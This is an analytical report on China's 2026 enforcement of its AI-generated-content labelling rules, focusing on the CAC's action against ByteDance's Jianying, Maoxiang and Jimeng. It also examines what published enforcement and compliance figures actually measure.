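On 28 April 2026, almost eight months after the rules took effect, the CAC announced that recent inspections had found labelling problems in ByteDance's Jianying and Maoxiang apps and on its Jimeng website. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, described the problems as a failure to label AI-generated content effectively.

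The CAC cited three legal texts, which TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists among others:

- the Cybersecurity Law
- the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which have applied to public AI services since August 2023
- the labelling Measures themselves

According to MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026), the CAC directed its local offices to summon the three services. The offices also ordered the operators to correct the problems, issued warnings and took action against the staff responsible.

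It is unclear what happened to those staff. Jiang wrote of "strict penalties", while TechNode described stricter accountability, which could also mean discipline within the company. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details.

English-language reports can also make the action look wider than it was. Several call the products CapCut and Dreamina, the names ByteDance uses abroad, but the CAC's action concerned the Chinese services. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration concluded investigation into CapCut, Jianying, Maoxiang, and Jimeng AI*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists CapCut and Jianying as if they were separate targets, so three products appear as four.

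### What the CAC did not disclose

The CAC did not say whether the visible label, the metadata record or both had failed. It also did not say how many files were affected, over what period, or by when the failures had to be corrected. It announced no fine, though the local authorities may have imposed one.

"Not effectively" could describe a service that never added labels, one that added them to some files only, or one whose labels were too small. The three products also create different things, so they may not have had the same fault:

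| Product | Main AI output | Labelling problem that would fit the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Jianying | Edited video | An exported video lacks the opening label or the metadata record |
| Maoxiang | Characters, stories and conversations | The app lacks a lasting notice near the conversation, or an exported file lacks a label |
| Jimeng | Images and videos | A file lacks the mark on the picture or the metadata record, or the service does not meet the conditions of Article 9 |

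The problems in the last column are possibilities under the rules, not findings. The CAC did not link the action in Jimeng's case to the paid downloads that OCPL described.

The announcement did not mention Doubao or Douyin, but their absence does not show that they complied, because the CAC did not publish a list of the services it had inspected. Without that list, readers also cannot tell whether ByteDance did worse than its competitors or whether inspectors simply looked at ByteDance first.

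### ByteDance's response

There is no known public response from ByteDance to the April action. The reports by Jiang and TechNode contain no comment from the company.

There is also no public proof that the three products now comply. Digital Policy Alert describes the investigation as concluded on the day of the announcement, but an order to correct a problem does not show that the problem was corrected. The CAC has not announced a follow-up inspection.

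Two documents from the end of the summer leave the matter unsettled. Douyin's anniversary announcement of 31 August covers only Douyin. Two days later, the CAC credited Doubao and several competitors with stronger labelling but did not mention Jimeng, Jianying or Maoxiang.

The CAC's statement about Doubao can be read in two ways. The Chinese text, which National Business Daily published as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), lists Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot as having responded actively to a campaign. Xinhua also reported that they had "stepped up compliance" with the labelling requirements.

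The newspaper app 羊城派 presented the same report as pressure from the regulator in *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), whose headline says the CAC urged Doubao and others to correct problems. However, the self-checks described in the article concern content harmful to minors, so even this version is not evidence of a labelling breach at Doubao. Neither version includes a test result or a figure for Doubao alone.

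### What the enforcement figures count

The April action was part of a series. On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced warnings, orders to correct and removals from app stores for apps that had not followed the Measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. Both actions dealt with labelling by services.

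Most of the later announcements were about users' accounts. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) covered a campaign in February. The OECD's AI incidents monitor summarised another around the start of May in *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). The CAC's September report gave the results of a broader campaign against AI misuse.

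Douyin then published two sets of its own figures in October. Beijing News reported the first in *抖音：利用“小海”AI形象卖惨带货相关账号及内容已被处置* (2026), and Guizhou's regional broadcaster republished the second as *抖音公告：加大打击力度！* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | Source | Accounts | Items | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | TechNode | 13,421 | Over 543,000 | Missing labels mixed with fabrication and impersonation |
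| Around May | OECD | Over 98,000 | Not given | AI content without proper labels |
| September | National Business Daily | Over 49,000 | Over 5.61 million | AI misuse in general |
| 23 October | Beijing News | Over 20,000 | Over 47,000 | Fake personas on Douyin, with or without AI |
| 28 October | Guizhou's broadcaster | 507,000 | 1.135 million | Rule-breaking on Douyin, in a notice about abusive AI marketing |

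The May figure appears closest to a count of labelling breaches, but it is also the least reliable. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, and it is unclear from it whether the total includes the February accounts.

The February campaign was officially about unlabelled content, but the cases included invented stories and the impersonation of public figures, which a label would not make acceptable. The total therefore includes both people who forgot a label and people who set out to deceive, and TechNode's report does not separate them.

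In September, the CAC also counted more than 2,400 websites and apps. The example cases it published included AI-altered versions of classic novels, fake disaster scenes, face-swapped celebrities and violent cartoons aimed at children. None involved only a missing label. Douyin accounts appeared in all six categories of cases against accounts, as did WeChat accounts.

The same report listed fines, warnings, removal from app stores and closure as penalties for AI services that refused to correct violations. These services had hosted sexual material or other content harmful to minors. The CAC did not report any fines for labelling breaches.

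Douyin's October notices show how much the totals depend on what a campaign counts. On 28 October, Douyin reported action against about ten times as many accounts in one month as the CAC had reported for its whole national campaign. Douyin was targeting accounts that use AI to mass-produce marketing content, such as fake blessings that ask viewers to like and share. It also sent the owners of 302,000 accounts to study its rules and take tests on them. It did not report how many of the 1.135 million videos lacked an AI label.

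The notice of 23 October covers staged rescues and invented hardship as well as AI. In one case, a network of accounts used a digital human called "Xiaohai" to win sympathy and sell goods. Douyin punished the accounts for deception but did not state whether the videos had been labelled.

The CAC's further totals from the short-video tagging drive cover all kinds of missing tags, not only those for AI content. No known figure covers AI labelling breaches on Douyin alone.

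### The official evidence of success

Officials have also published figures on how many labels companies add. On 1 September 2026, Beijing's internet regulator reported that 68 large technology companies in the city had adopted both visible and hidden labels. According to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026), the companies had labelled 597 billion items at generation and more than 800 million during distribution.

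That is almost 750 labels at generation for every one in distribution. These figures, like the CAC's earlier totals, do not show how much AI content went unlabelled.

The regulator also reported that the companies could "largely" recognise one another's labels. If so, Douyin should now be able to read records from most of the other companies' generators, which it wanted to do in 2023. Journalists could check this by repeating the 2025 upload test with files from several services.

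In one survey, 76.4% of respondents said they had noticed more AI labels. Xi'an Jiaotong University has produced figures on public scepticism towards content and the time needed to trace it. No description of the methods is available for the survey or the university's figures, so readers cannot tell who took part, what they were asked or how the researchers measured tracing time.

Even a sound survey would leave the main question unanswered. People may see more labels because platforms label a larger share of AI content, or because there is more AI content to label. Greater scepticism is also ambiguous, since people may start to doubt real videos as well as AI-generated ones.

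Xinhua has reported a trade in removing AI labels, and OCPL describes tools and paid services for it as readily available. 央视网, the website of the state broadcaster CCTV, gave an example in *网店3个月内遭遇9起AI造假退款!强制标识背后的两难困局*. A family that sells citrus fruit online received nine refund claims in three months, with photos of rotten or shrivelled fruit. One photo had what looked like the remains of a cropped watermark.

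The family sent the shopping platform its own videos of the fruit being packed, but the platform rejected the appeal for lack of evidence. Its customer service could not tell whether AI had made the photos. Neither the platform nor the image generator is named, so the case is not evidence about ByteDance. It is also unclear whether the rules cover the photos, because a photo sent to support a refund claim may not count as content that a user "publishes".

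Experts have complained that platforms apply different standards. OCPL attributes much of the variation to business interests, because a platform built on personal exchange has reason to remove automated accounts, while one that earns money from traffic may tolerate more AI content. Xiaohongshu, for example, reported over one million cases of AI-related misconduct from January to April 2026. More than 800,000 were AI-run accounts and nearly 150,000 were fake posts, so even this unusually detailed count does not show how many posts lacked a label.

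OCPL concludes that the authorities tolerate some non-compliance and use repeated campaigns to keep it within limits, instead of holding every platform to a fixed detection rate. It compares the 960,000 items removed in one two-month campaign with the more than 130 million videos uploaded to the Chinese internet each day. The removals equal less than 1% of one day's uploads, although most of those videos are presumably not AI-generated and the campaign did not target only missing labels.
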